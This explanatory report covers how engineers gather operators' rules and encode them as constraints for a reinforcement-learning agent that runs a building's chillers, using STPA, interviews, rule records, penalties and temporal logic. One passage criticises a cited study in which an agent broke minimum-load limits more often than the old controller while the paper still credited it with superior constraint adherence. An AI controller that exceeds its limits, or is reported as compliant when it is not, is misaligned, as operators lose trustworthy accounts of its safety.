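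The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as a damaged compressor or a clinic without cooling, and the conditions that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of the commands and the readings that come back. In a cooling plant, the agent sends a command to the building management system, which passes it to the chiller's own controller. For each command, the team asks whether harm could result if the agent fails to give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it in force too long or not long enough. The table applies these four questions to "stop chiller 2". Its times are placeholders, and a real team would use the manufacturer's figures.

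| Question | How harm could follow | Candidate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The load falls at night, but both chillers keep running so lightly that gas surges backwards through the compressors | Stop chiller 2 when the load on each machine has been below its minimum for 10 minutes |
| Given wrongly | Chiller 1 is out for repair, so the clinic loses all cooling | Stop chiller 2 only while another chiller is running and can carry the expected load |
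| Wrong timing or order | The chilled water pump stops before the compressor, and the still water freezes inside the chiller | Keep the pump on until the compressor has stopped, and for 5 minutes afterwards |
| Wrong duration | The chiller restarts while its motor is hot, or stands idle for months and fails when someone needs it | Keep chiller 2 off for at least 30 minutes, and run it at least once every two weeks |

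The operator's account of the September evening did not mention the order of the pump and compressor, because the pump worked properly. Asking about order still uncovers the rule. A "stop" takes only a moment, so the question about duration has to refer to how long the chiller stays off. A similar issue of duration arose in the trial, where the chillers had to share running time over several weeks. Luo and colleagues dealt with it by leaving the order in which the chillers started and stopped outside the agent's control.

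Some of these rules may already exist in the chiller's own controller, which usually blocks restarts while the motor is hot. The register should record any that do, and the agent should still have them, or it will make plans that depend on a restart the chiller will block.

The trial's agent had 12 action values, so a full pass would take 48 questions, and up to 96 if the team repeated them for both of a plant's operating modes (compressors running, and compressors off in cold weather). STPA makes it harder to overlook a command, but it does not supply the numbers. It also depends on what the participants know, so if none of them knows that still water can freeze inside a chiller, the question about order will get no useful answer.

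### Asking for a verdict on concrete situations

Practitioners can judge a case more easily than they can state a rule, so an interviewer can also describe a situation and ask whether they would allow the controller's proposed action. For example, it is 2 p.m. on a humid day, the clinic is open, one chiller is running, and the controller proposes to raise the supply water temperature to 47°F. The practitioner accepts or rejects the proposal and gives a reason.

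The simulation interview is similar, and Militello and colleagues found that a pencil-and-paper scenario was enough as long as the situation was challenging. NDMA reports a commercial example in which experienced assessors looked at pictures of damaged cars and described the cues they used to classify the damage. With training based on their answers, people with no more than seven months' experience took over work that had needed experts with decades of experience. Practitioners submitted this account themselves, and it doesn't show how well an open interview would have worked.

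Concrete cases are especially good for finding numbers. If a practitioner who rejects one temperature would also reject every warmer one, each verdict can halve the remaining range. The number of verdicts needed to find a limit within a range of width W, to a precision of δ, is

$$n=\left\lceil \log_2\frac{W}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

For a range of 40 to 52°F and a precision of half a degree, n is 5. If the limit depends on other conditions, the operator has to give five verdicts for each combination of them. Two yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the clinic is open and whether the day is humid, have four combinations and require 20 verdicts. Ten such conditions have 1,024 combinations and require 5,120 verdicts, which is too many to ask of any operator.

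An open interview is better than concrete cases at finding which conditions matter. Someone can say "It depends whether the clinic is open" in a few seconds, and that removes hundreds of combinations. So it makes sense to interview first, then use concrete cases to set the numbers and test the list of conditions. Militello and colleagues compared structured interviews with unstructured ones, so their results do not show how much an accept-or-reject session would add.

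The most useful cases for testing the list of rules satisfy every rule but look strange. If the practitioner rejects one, a rule is missing. Someone has to invent these cases before an agent exists, but later the agent's own proposals can supply them. The engineer should also include situations that the existing controller produces every week. If one of these breaks a rule and the practitioner accepts it, the rule is too tight or lacks an exception.

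An operator judging a case on paper can't hear the compressor, and may accept something that she would stop within a minute in the plant room. Asking her what she would check before agreeing recovers some of the missing information.

### Whom to ask

Length of service alone is a poor guide to expertise. Hoffman distinguishes a journeyman, who can do a day's work unsupervised and may stay at that level for life, from an expert, whom colleagues regard highly and who can handle rare and tough cases. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases* selected doctors who had a specialist certificate, at least five years of full-time work and a reputation among their peers as experts. At a plant, the engineer could ask each operator whom they would phone at 3 a.m. if a chiller wouldn't start.

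Operators cannot supply every rule. The service technician knows what wears out the machines, and the controls contractor knows why the control program contains odd constants. Hoffman also recommends interviewing people who depend on the practitioners' work, such as pilots who rely on weather forecasters. In a building with a clinic, the clinic's manager may be the only person who knows which room has problems first when the air gets damp.

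Militello and colleagues generally recommend three to five experts. *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response* gives five or six as the number after which critical decision interviews usually stop producing new material. Those numbers may be too low for a list of constraints, where a rule that only one person knows can matter as much as one that everybody mentions. If each person mentions a given rule with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of n people mentions it is

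$$P(\text{missed})=(1-p)^n$$

If p is 0.3, roughly what the studies of surgeons suggest for decisions described without help, three people will all miss the rule 34% of the time, and five will all miss it 17% of the time. More interviews of the same kind help less than the formula implies, because practitioners are not independent. A rule that seems too obvious for one operator to mention will seem obvious to the next. Interviewing a technician or a clinic manager is probably more useful than interviewing a sixth operator.

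### When shifts disagree

In the Navy part of the test by Militello and colleagues, two experienced instructors agreed on the importance of suggested changes to a training manual only 34% of the time. They had served on different types of ship, where the job was very different. Disagreement between a day shift and a night shift may have a similar cause. If the day operator says that two chillers must always run and the night operator runs one, each may be right for the load they see. The rule then needs a condition based on load.

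When two people give different limits, the interviewer can check whether they really disagree by presenting the same situation to both, separately at first so that the senior person doesn't settle the matter by rank. If they still disagree, someone responsible for the plant has to choose. Until then, the tighter limit is usually the safer one to give the agent, provided that the agent still has an action it can take. The register should keep both versions and the reasons for each, because a limit that began as a compromise is worth reviewing later.

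### The cost in hours

The published figures give a rough estimate of the time needed. Militello and colleagues allowed three hours for each interview, and their students spent four hours analysing two of them. At that rate, five interviews with two interviewers present would take 15 hours of practitioners' time, 30 hours of interviewers' time and about 10 hours of analysis. Training the two interviewers for eight hours each, as in the Navy study, adds 16 hours. If four people spend five minutes on each of the 48 STPA questions, that adds another 16 person-hours. Spending an hour on concrete cases with each practitioner adds 10, counting the practitioner and one interviewer. The total is just under 100 person-hours, excluding the time to read documents and write formulas. Training a whole workforce takes much longer. In the petroleum project, the 22 engineers in the main group spent a combined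 462 hours in training.

### How the cooling trial collected its rules

Some of the 83 limits in the cooling trial depended on values that the facility managers had picked. Luo and colleagues give little other detail in their main text about the discussions behind the list. They don't report how many people they interviewed, what they asked or how long the process took. Readers therefore can't tell whether the limits came from a systematic search or from whatever came up in conversation, and another team couldn't repeat the procedure.

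Luo and colleagues turned the data faults they found at the first site into a checklist, which made the same job much quicker at the second. A register of rules could be reused in a similar way, as questions for the next plant's operators rather than limits to copy. For future work, the team suggests finding a better way to translate what customers want into terms an agent can use, and using human feedback more directly to teach the agent. Someone judging a deployment today can ask for its register, including the names of the people behind each rule and the candidate rules that were rejected.

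## Writing limits as inequalities on actions and observations

An operator might tell the interviewer, "Keep the supply water cold enough when it is muggy." A colleague on the next shift would understand her, but an agent needs a rule that specifies which thermometer to use, what temperature is cold enough, and when the air counts as muggy. A rule record adds these details to the rule's entry in the register so that a programmer could code it without guessing. The entries below are invented examples for a plant like those in the cooling trial.

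| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Thermometer in the common supply pipe |
| Threshold | No higher than 45 |
| Unit | °F |
| Window | Every five-minute reading over the next 15 minutes |
| Guard | Clinic open and outdoor dew point above 60°F; ends when the clinic closes or the dew point falls below 58°F |
| Tolerance | Up to 1°F over for less than 15 minutes; no violation counts in the first 15 minutes after the guard switches on |
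| Response to violation | Within the tolerance, log it; beyond it, return control to the existing controller until an operator switches the agent back on |
| Reason | Warmer water leaves the clinic's air damp |
| Source | Day-shift operator, in an interview; the clinic manager agreed |
| Owner | Facility manager |

### The choices behind the entries

Settling the reason first helps, because most of the other entries depend on it. Air handlers blow air across coils filled with chilled water, and moisture condenses on the coils if they are cold enough. In a note on its energy standard 90.1, ASHRAE warns that a plant can lose control of humidity if it raises the water temperature too aggressively based on outdoor temperature. The owner can also use the reason to decide when to delete the rule, for example if the clinic moves out. The source and the owner are often different people, since the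 operator who knows a rule may have no authority to change it.

The limit in the record applies to the water temperature in the supply pipe, which is used as a proxy for humidity in the clinic. A humidity sensor in the clinic would more directly measure the dampness that the rule is meant to prevent, but the agent's commands affect the clinic only through the air handlers, which it does not control. The limit is on the supply temperature because that is probably much easier to predict.

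"Muggy" also has to be defined by a number, and dew point, the temperature at which water vapour starts to condense, is a better measure than relative humidity. Relative humidity compares the moisture in the air with the most that air can hold at that temperature, so it can differ when the amount of moisture is the same. Air at 80°F and 50% relative humidity contains about as much moisture as air at 70°F and 70%, and both have a dew point close to 60°F, but a guard set at 60% relative humidity would apply only to the second. ASHRAE (2024) uses dew point in an addendum to Guideline 36 on humid buildings, which caps the supply air temperature much as the operator's rule caps the water temperature.

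Published scales differ on the dew point at which air becomes muggy. SciJinks' *What Is Humidity?*, a page for schools from the US weather agency NOAA, puts "muggy evenings" at dew points between 55 and 65°F. Penn State's *What to Do With Dew Points* calls the air "a tad" muggy at 60°F and muggy at 65°F. Both describe how people feel, which may not match what the clinic's coils can handle. For ordinary comfort cooling, ASHRAE gives 55 to 60°F as the range over which to tighten the limit. The engineer could also ask the operator which days last month were muggy and look up their dew points.

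ASHRAE also lets the designer choose whether to measure the dew point outdoors, in the air returning from the rooms, or in the rooms. An outdoor sensor misses moisture that people and kitchens add indoors. Return air shows only the building's average, so a single damp room will probably go unnoticed. Room sensors are the most direct and energy-efficient option, but they cost the most to install and maintain, and one faulty sensor can lock the control loop and waste energy. ASHRAE therefore recommends setting humidity limits only in rooms that need them, even if every room has a sensor.

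The guard switches on and off at different values because a single value can make equipment swing back and forth. The trade magazine Engineered Systems describes an art storage vault where the chilled water valve moved between about 20% open and at least 80% open several times an hour, as the controls alternated between cooling and drying the air. A small gap between the humidity settings could have prevented much of this. The record sets no limit when the guard is off, so the plant needs a second record for dry days. Without it, the agent may warm the water until it reaches another limit.

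According to PNNL's *Large Commercial Buildings*, a guide from a US government laboratory, a chiller gains about 2% in efficiency for each degree of warmer chilled water. Lowering the limit from 48 to 45°F to be safe therefore reduces chiller efficiency by about 6% whenever the agent would otherwise run at the limit.

### Tolerance and what follows a violation

Operators forgive small or brief violations, so the record has to define "small" and "brief". ASHRAE's addendum does this for damp rooms with alarms that increase in urgency from Level 4 to Level 2. A room up to 2°F over its dew point limit triggers Level 4 after 6 hours, Level 3 after 12 and Level 2 after 24. A room more than 2°F over triggers Level 3 after 2 hours, and one more than 4°F over triggers Level 2 after 8 hours.

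Read literally, these clauses contain two mistakes. A room 1°F over its limit all day gets a Level 2 alarm, but a room 3°F over all day never gets past Level 3. A room below its limit also satisfies "less than or equal to" 2°F above it, so code that copied the wording exactly would set off alarms for dry rooms. A human reader sees what the committee meant. Replacing the condition in the first three clauses with "more than 0°F over" would correct both mistakes in the code.

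Any tolerance for violating a limit should be written down before the agent runs. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes an agent at an Australian university that ran the chillers below their minimum load more often than the rule-based controller did. The paper plays this down because the violations were brief and happened when the campus needed less than 300 kW of cooling, and it still credits the agent with "superior constraint adherence". But a minimum load matters mainly when demand is low, so the same reasoning would excuse most of the violations the limit is meant to prevent. If the study had set a tolerance of ten minutes in advance, readers could have checked the claim.

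The record also needs a grace period, because switching on a guard can itself create a violation. If the water is at 47.5°F when the air turns humid and the limit drops from 48 to 45°F, the water is suddenly 2.5°F too warm. ASHRAE handles a similar case by ignoring a room's requests for drier air after a setpoint change, for 5 minutes per degree of difference, up to 30 minutes. By that formula, the plant would have 12.5 minutes to cool the water.

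If a violation exceeds the tolerance, control usually returns to the existing controller, and the record should include who or what returns control to the agent. In the cooling trial, Luo and colleagues relied on a Trane operator to flip a switch. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt that resumes automatically once the temperature is back in range. The automatic method loses less running time, but the agent could repeat the same mistake many times before anyone investigated.

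### The facility configuration

The trial's team kept its rules in a *facility configuration*, which lists each plant's sensors, actions, objective and constraints. Every constraint is an inequality. The simplest kind limits a single command, such as a<sub>1</sub> ≤ 42, where a<sub>1</sub> is the temperature setpoint of one chiller. Each of the 12 action values had a permitted range, such as 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute for the flow through the condenser water pumps. Lower and upper limits on 12 values make only 24 inequalities, so if the 59 action constraints include these ranges, at least 35 others must link values to each other or to conditions at the plant. One such constraint might require at least as many condenser pumps as chillers to run.

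The configuration also defines a step size for each continuous value, and the agent can change that value only by whole steps. Specifying a limit more finely than the step has no effect. If a setpoint moves in half degrees from 44°F, an upper limit of 44.8°F works the same as one of 44.5°F.

For observation constraints, the team added a restriction to simplify the agent's work. One side of the inequality had to be a single sensor that the agent's actions can affect, called the constrained observation. The other side, the bound, could be any function of constants and measurements. The rule about muggy weather fits this form if the guard goes into the bound:

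$$\max(\theta_{t+1},\theta_{t+2},\theta_{t+3})\le u_t,\qquad u_t=\begin{cases}45 & \text{if the guard is on}\\ 48 & \text{if it is off}\end{cases}$$

Here θ is the reading in the supply pipe, and the three readings cover the next 15 minutes. The value 48 comes from the second record, for dry days.

Some rules are harder to write as inequalities, such as minimum lift, the smallest allowed difference between the condenser water and chilled water temperatures. An engineer can require the condenser water temperature to be at least the chilled water temperature plus the minimum lift. But the agent can change the chilled water temperature too, so if the software calculates the bound from the current reading, a command that warms the chilled water may reduce the lift below the minimum without the check detecting it. It is safer to have the building management system calculate the lift as a separate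 reading, which the agent can predict and compare with a constant.

### Predicting the highest reading

An upper limit of 45°F holds for the next 15 minutes if the highest reading in that time is at most 45°F. So for each "≤" rule, the trial's team trained a neural network output to predict the constrained sensor's maximum over the horizon, and for each "≥" rule, its minimum. For example, if the plant's records show readings of 44.2, 45.6 and 44.8°F after a command, the training target for that command is 45.6°F, which breaks the limit, although the average of the three, 44.9°F, would satisfy it.

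A rule can change considerably depending on whether it limits the extreme or the average. In Darmstadt, the manufacturer of two gas-fired units that produce heat and electricity asks for a *mean* running time of at least three hours, but the agent's designers enforced three hours for every run. A two-hour run followed by a four-hour run would satisfy the manufacturer's rule but violate the designers' rule.

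A maximum contains no information about duration. One reading of 45.6°F gives the same target as three in a row, so it cannot express the record's tolerance of 1°F for less than 15 minutes. Two predictions together can:

$$\max(\theta_{t+1},\theta_{t+2},\theta_{t+3})\le 46\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min(\theta_{t+1},\theta_{t+2},\theta_{t+3})\le 45$$

The left inequality requires every reading to be within one degree of the limit, and the right one requires at least one of the three to be at or below 45°F. In the trial, "≤" always applied to the maximum reading, so a configuration that followed this convention would need an extra option to express the right inequality.

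Even with good predictions, a command may exceed the limit. The team trained its networks to minimise the squared error, so they predict the average outcome for a given situation and command. If actual peaks are spread evenly around that average, a command with a predicted peak of exactly 45°F will exceed the limit about half the time. The trial's agent kept an extra margin when the predictions of its ten networks differed, but the networks can make similar predictions and still all miss a sudden rise in demand. It is better to allow for this with a margin in the agent's settings and keep the recorded threshold at 45. If an engineer enters 44 instead, nobody can tell later which number the operator gave.

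The prediction must also include the grace period. If the water is at 47.5°F when the limit drops to 45°F, the reading five minutes later will be too high whatever the agent does. Without the grace period, every possible command would then have a predicted maximum above the limit, and an agent like the one in the trial would find no permitted command and hand the plant back to the existing controller at the start of every muggy spell.

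### A bound that moves with the weather

Luo and colleagues print one of their more complex constraints. With the innermost expression written separately as y, it is:

$$y=l_1+(o_1-l_2)\,\frac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2},\qquad t_1\le\min\Big(h_3,\ 3+\max\big(h_1,\ \min(y,\ l_1)\big)\Big)$$

They explain only that t<sub>1</sub> is a temperature and that the h, l and o symbols are a mix of measurements and values chosen by the facility manager, which may change over time. The formula's shape suggests a limit that falls as some outside measurement o<sub>1</sub>, probably the outdoor temperature, rises. Engineers often use rules of this shape. EnergyPlus, a building simulation program, defines an outdoor reset by two setpoints at two outdoor temperatures, which gives the same four numbers as l<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>, l<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>. IES, which makes similar software, describes a reference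 schedule from a US energy code in which the chilled water is at 56°F when it is 60°F or colder outdoors and at 44°F when it is 80°F or hotter, and changes linearly in between.

Read from the inside out, the formula starts with a straight line that equals l<sub>1</sub> when the outside measurement is l<sub>2</sub>, and h<sub>1</sub> when it is h<sub>2</sub>. The inner "min" and the "max" flatten the line beyond those two points. The 3 is presumably a tolerance above the target temperature, and h<sub>3</sub> is a ceiling that applies in any weather. With the invented values l<sub>1</sub> = 50, h<sub>1</sub> = 42, l<sub>2</sub> = 60, h<sub>2</sub> = 80 and h<sub>3</sub> = 52, the steps work out as follows.

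| Outside measurement | Straight line | After flattening | Plus 3 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 52 | 50 | 53 | 52 |
| 70 | 46 | 46 | 49 | 49 |
| 90 | 38 | 42 | 45 | 45 |

Swapping l<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>1</sub> by mistake would fix the bound at 52°F in all weather, which is 7°F too warm on the hottest days. The mistake is easy to make if the h stands for "high", because h<sub>1</sub> is the lower of the two water temperatures. With l<sub>1</sub> = 42 and h<sub>1</sub> = 50, the inner "min" can never exceed 42, so the "max" is always 50. Adding 3 gives 53, which the ceiling reduces to 52.

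This error raises no alarm because the formula still produces a plausible number, and the agent has plenty of permitted actions and never breaks the limit. At PNNL's rate of 2% per degree, water 7°F warmer would make the chillers about 14% more efficient, so the mistake might well look like a success in the monthly report. The first sign of trouble would probably be a complaint from the clinic.

Swapping l<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> instead reverses the rule, so the bound becomes 45 when the outside measurement is 55 and 52 when it is 90. The bound at 70 is still 49, so an engineer who tested the formula only on a mild day would miss the error. The tests need to include at least one value below the range, one inside it and one above it.

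Checking the order of the entries would catch either swap. Before calculating its setpoint, EnergyPlus tests whether the low outdoor temperature is below the high one and whether the setpoint for cold weather is above the one for hot weather. Whoever builds a configuration can add the same two tests for every bound of this kind and refuse to start the agent if either fails.

### Hard rules, soft rules and the price of a degree

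A hard rule may never be broken, while a soft rule may be broken at a cost or within a tolerance. Chervonyi and colleagues combine the two for each quantity in their simulator with a record of four limits, which must satisfy

$$\text{hard lower}\le\text{soft lower}<\text{soft upper}\le\text{hard upper}$$

For supply water, the four limits might be 38, 40, 45 and 48°F. Between 40 and 45°F, the simulator applies no penalty and keeps running. Between 45 and 48°F, the designer can have it subtract a penalty from the reward. Above 48°F, the simulation ends, just as a real plant would switch the agent off. Every violation also appears in the agent's observations.

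The heating network in Darmstadt has a soft target and hard limits on different sensors in the same storage tank, so a single rule for "the tank temperature" would not capture both. The soft target at the top of the tank is 70°C when the factory is in production and 55°C otherwise, and only readings below the target count against the agent. The hard limits require the middle of the tank to stay between 45 and 85°C in production and between 40 and 85°C otherwise.

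In the trial, action constraints were hard and observation constraints were soft, but the team found it very hard to get anyone to put a penalty value on breaking a soft one. An example shows why. Suppose the reward is

$$r=-E-c\cdot\max(0,\ \theta-45)$$

where E is the energy used in five minutes, in kilowatt-hours, and c is the penalty for each degree above the limit. Ignoring the pumps, a chiller that draws 300 kW saves about 6 kW for each degree of warmer water, or 0.5 kWh in five minutes. If c is 0.7, breaking the rule costs more than it saves, and the agent keeps to 45°F. When the load doubles and the chillers draw 600 kW, each degree saves 1 kWh, and the agent goes over the limit. A penalty that works on a mild day therefore fails on a hot afternoon, when the air is likely to be at its muggiest.

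To choose c well, the facility manager would need to know how much energy the agent could save by breaking the rule at each load, which nobody running a plant has had to calculate.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the general case for stating limits directly. It argues that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own because it only weighs one quantity against another, often in different units. A limit has the same units as the quantity it restricts. Relaxing a limit from 45 to 46°F is a visible change that others can question, whereas lowering a coefficient looks like routine tuning.

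They mainly criticise a cruder penalty than the one above, applied to the whole quantity instead of only the excess over the limit. At a plant, this would mean penalising every degree of water temperature. If each extra degree saved the same amount of energy, the agent would choose the coldest water available when the penalty per degree was larger than that saving, and the warmest when it was smaller. No penalty per degree would make it settle at 45°F. Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result for minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below a set level, for x between 0 and π/2. Every coefficient leads to one end of the range or, at a single value, to a tie between the two ends, but the correct answer is in between. Penalising only the excess avoids this problem, but the coefficient still has to be large enough for the worst conditions.

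Finding a good coefficient also takes repeated trials. In one of their examples, finding a penalty that removed half of a neural network's connections took seven full training runs, while a method that adjusts the penalty during training needed one. The comparison comes from image and data classification rather than plant control, but the problem is probably worse at a plant. The trial's team had no accurate simulator, so testing seven penalties would have meant seven periods of running real chillers.

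Penalties are still appropriate for preferences that nobody considers binding, as Ramirez and colleagues accept. They also acknowledge that an agent may violate a limit on new data even if it satisfied that limit in training. Lademann and colleagues report that the Darmstadt agent's designers used penalties for temperature deviations and for switching machines on, neither of which has a market price. The designers expressed energy and maintenance costs in money and set the other weights relative to those, using the existing controller as a reference. Nobody had to name a price, but the weights may reflect a balance that nobody deliberately chose. The agent ran stably at the factory but performed much worse than in simulation, and the results don't show how much the weights contributed.

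The agent built by Luo and colleagues planned to stay within each observation limit instead of weighing violations against energy use. The plant switched the agent off automatically if a reading exceeded its limit by more than a set tolerance. The limit and the tolerance are both in the sensor's own units, so a facility manager can specify them without thinking about energy.

### Rules apply to readings

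An inequality compares two numbers in a computer, which reflect the water temperature only indirectly. The trial's agent could command 47°F under a 45°F rule only because the thermometers in the chiller and the common pipe disagreed. When only one chiller is running, the two thermometers measure nearly the same water, so their readings should differ only slightly, because of their positions. Luo and colleagues plotted the two sets of readings against each other and found that they had drifted apart, but the plot cannot show which thermometer was right.

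A technician can therefore change the effect of a rule without editing it. During the trial, someone recalibrated the thermometers in the chillers, and the readings jumped. An agent that had learned to command 47°F would then have delivered water that measured 47°F in the pipe until the agent had collected enough new data to correct itself. Recalibrating the pipe thermometer would be a bigger change. If that thermometer had been reading 2°F low, the same 45°F limit would require water 2°F colder than before, and energy use would rise for no apparent reason. The rule record should therefore give the sensor's exact location and last calibration date, and the technician should tell the rule's owner before adjusting the sensor.

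The trial's team also found mismatched units, which cause similar trouble. If a rule says "≤ 45" in Fahrenheit but the thermometer reports in Celsius, a reading of 7.2 (45°F) satisfies the rule, and so does every other reading until the water reaches 113°F, so the limit is in effect gone. The same mismatch in a rule that says "≥ 40" makes the water appear far too cold, so every command fails the check and somebody notices within minutes. Engineers should therefore check most carefully the upper temperature limits that the agent never comes near.

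Temperature differences convert differently from temperature readings. The 3 in the trial's nested bound is a difference, so if the unit is Fahrenheit, it converts to 1.7°C. Converting it like a thermometer reading gives −16°C, which makes the limit impossible to meet, so the programmer will quickly notice the mistake. A programmer who forgets to convert it allows a difference of 3°C, or 5.4°F, and probably won't notice. Even ASHRAE's humidity addendum gives a difference of 2°C as 4°F in one clause and 3°F in another, when the exact figure is 3.6°F. A record that gives both units should specify which one applies.

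A sensor can also fail without appearing to. If the pipe thermometer sticks at 44°F, the 45°F rule looks satisfied however warm the water gets. The trial's software filled short gaps in the data with earlier readings, which kept the agent running but meant it might check a limit against old data. For each sensor in a rule, the engineer should decide how old a reading may be, and how long it may stay exactly the same, before the agent must hand back control. Chervonyi and colleagues included frozen and drifting sensors as test scenarios in their simulator, so a team with a simulator can test these settings before the agent controls real equipment.

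## Writing rules about time, order and exceptions

Many operating rules apply over periods much longer than the 15 minutes of the supply water limit. In the cooling trial, the chillers were not to turn on and off more than once every two hours, which Luo and colleagues say was to keep them from cycling too frequently. An engineer programming this rule could interpret it in at least four ways.

### Four readings of the two-hour rule

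Suppose a chiller starts at 10:00, stops at 12:05 and starts again at 12:20.

| Reading | What must last at least two hours | In this log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum run time | From a start to the next stop | 125 minutes | Met |
| Minimum off time | From a stop to the next start | 15 minutes | Broken |
| Start-to-start interval | From a start to the next start | 140 minutes | Met |
| At most one switch in any two hours | From any start or stop to the next | 15 minutes | Broken |

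A single chiller's starts and stops alternate, so allowing one switch in any two hours is the same as requiring both a two-hour minimum run time and a two-hour minimum off time. Requiring only two hours between starts is the loosest reading, because a chiller that meets either minimum also meets this requirement. This reading allows up to 12 starts a day, while the one-switch reading allows six.

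Showing an operator two logs is enough to find out which of four readings they have in mind: a minimum run time, a minimum off time, a minimum start-to-start interval, or at most one switch. The first log, with a stop at 12:05, breaks the minimum off time and the one-switch rule. The second has a start at 10:00, a stop at 10:30 and a start at 13:00, and it breaks the minimum run time and the one-switch rule. An operator who accepts both logs wants a start-to-start interval, and one who rejects both wants at most one switch. An operator who accepts only the first wants a minimum run time, and one who accepts only the second wants a minimum off time.

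The engineer also has to ask whether the rule applies to each chiller or to the whole plant. If the rule allows only one switch in two hours across a plant with three chillers, and the first starts at 6:00, the third can't start until 10:00. If the rule applies to each chiller separately, all three can start within minutes.

Luo and colleagues explain that before turning off a chiller, the agent had to predict whether the remaining ones could provide enough cooling for the next two hours. This fits a minimum off time or the one-switch reading. With only a minimum run time or a start-to-start interval, the chiller in the table could restart at 12:20, so the agent wouldn't need a two-hour forecast. It also wouldn't need one if an idle chiller could take over, so the rule may have applied to the number of chillers running rather than to each machine.

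The rule spans two hours, or 24 five-minute steps, but the agent's learned model predicted only three steps ahead. The team therefore wrote a separate program, based on expert advice and historical data, to decide how many chillers to run. The learned model received that decision and chose everything else, so it never had to plan that far ahead.

### Minimum and mean run times

In Darmstadt, the agent's designers turned the manufacturer's three-hour mean run time for the heat and power units into a three-hour minimum. Lademann and colleagues report that the designers enforced this minimum with an action mask, which removes forbidden commands from the agent's choices.

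The manufacturer's rule, which requires a mean run of three hours, is much looser than the mask. One run of 31 hours and 14 runs of one hour would meet it. The manufacturer is presumably concerned about wear from starting, and the rule limits starts to an average of one for every three hours of running, however unevenly they are spread.

A rule about mean run time must also specify the period over which the mean is calculated. Otherwise, a short run can't be said to break the rule, because later long runs may bring the mean back up. A minimum run time is much easier to enforce, because software can check it every time the agent tries to stop a unit. However, the mask forbids a two-hour run even when the mean is well above three hours. The agent's runs averaged 4.4 hours in simulation, so the manufacturer's rule would have allowed some shorter ones.

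### Temporal logic

Temporal logic can express such rules without ambiguity. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, starts with statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the pump is on". It combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time.

| Operator | True now if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Next (X) | The statement is true at the next step | The chiller is off at the next step |
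| Always (G) | It is true at this step and every later one | The water is never above 48°F |
| Eventually (F) | It is true at this step or some later one | Chiller 2 runs at some point |
| Until (U) | One statement stays true until another becomes true, and the other does become true | The pump runs until the compressor stops |

LTL describes the order of events but doesn't measure time. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time windows to the operators and lets the statements be inequalities on sensor readings. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) writes each inequality as a requirement that a function of the readings be at least zero. For example, "At most 45°F" becomes 45 − θ ≥ 0, where θ is the water temperature.

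The four readings of the two-hour rule look like this in STL, with times in minutes:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimum run time:}\quad & G(\text{start}\Rightarrow G_{[0,120)}\,\text{on})\\
\text{minimum off time:}\quad & G(\text{stop}\Rightarrow G_{[0,120)}\,\text{off})\\
\text{start-to-start interval:}\quad & G(\text{start}\Rightarrow G_{(0,120)}\,\text{not start})\\
\text{at most one switch:}\quad & G(\text{switch}\Rightarrow G_{(0,120)}\,\text{not switch})
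\end{aligned}$$

The arrow means "if … then", and a switch is a start or a stop. The formula for the minimum off time means that at every moment, if the chiller stops, it is off from then until just before 120 minutes have passed. The round bracket before the 0 in the last two formulas excludes the present moment, because otherwise every start would violate the rule it triggers.

Some of the operators don't mean quite what the same words mean in everyday English. In LTL, "the pump runs until the compressor stops" is false if the compressor never stops, even if the pump never stops either. An engineer who writes this probably means "always, if the compressor is on, the pump is on". To keep the pump running for five minutes after the compressor stops, the engineer can add a second formula, G(compressor stop ⇒ G<sub>[0,5]</sub> pump on).

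A rule that uses "eventually" needs a deadline. If a rule requires chiller 2 to run eventually, no log can show a violation, because the chiller may still run after the log ends. If the rule requires it to run at least once every two weeks, a log can show a violation. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) note in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* that every temporal logic constraint combines a safety part (something must never happen) with a liveness part (something must happen). For a plant, it makes sense to give every liveness part a time window.

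Rules must also be checked on logs that end. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of LTL for finite records. In it, an "always" rule is true if nothing has broken it by the last step, and an "eventually" rule is false if the event has not happened by then. A log that ends ten minutes after a power cut, with the cooling still off, would therefore violate "restore the clinic's cooling within 30 minutes", although the operators still had 20 minutes left. Violation counts should exclude such unfinished cases.

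Neither logic has an operator for averages, so to express the manufacturer's rule in Darmstadt, an engineer would have the software calculate the mean run time over a chosen period and treat the result as another reading.

### The margin by which a rule is met

An STL formula is true or false, but it also has a *robustness*, the margin by which the readings meet or break it. Take the rule "at most 45°F for 15 minutes" and the readings 43, 44.2 and 44.6°F. The margins are 2, 0.8 and 0.4, and for an "always" rule the smallest one counts:

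$$\rho=\min(45-43,\ 45-44.2,\ 45-44.6)=0.4$$

A reading of 45.6°F would make the robustness −0.6, and the negative sign means that the rule is broken. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in the window, because one good moment is enough. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, since both parts have to hold. (Bozkurt and colleagues print the larger of the two for "and", which must be a slip, because one satisfied rule would then hide a broken one.)

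The trial's upper limits on sensor readings were "always" rules too, with a robustness equal to the limit minus the highest reading.

The number is useful for comparing two compliant afternoons, but a margin of 0.4°F gives little reassurance at a plant where two thermometers differ by 2°F. Combining rules with "and" takes the smallest of their margins, which can mean comparing degrees with minutes. If the water is 0.4°F below its limit and a chiller has exceeded its minimum run time by five minutes, the result is 0.4, but only because of the units. The engineer can first divide each margin by a typical value, though someone has to choose that value.

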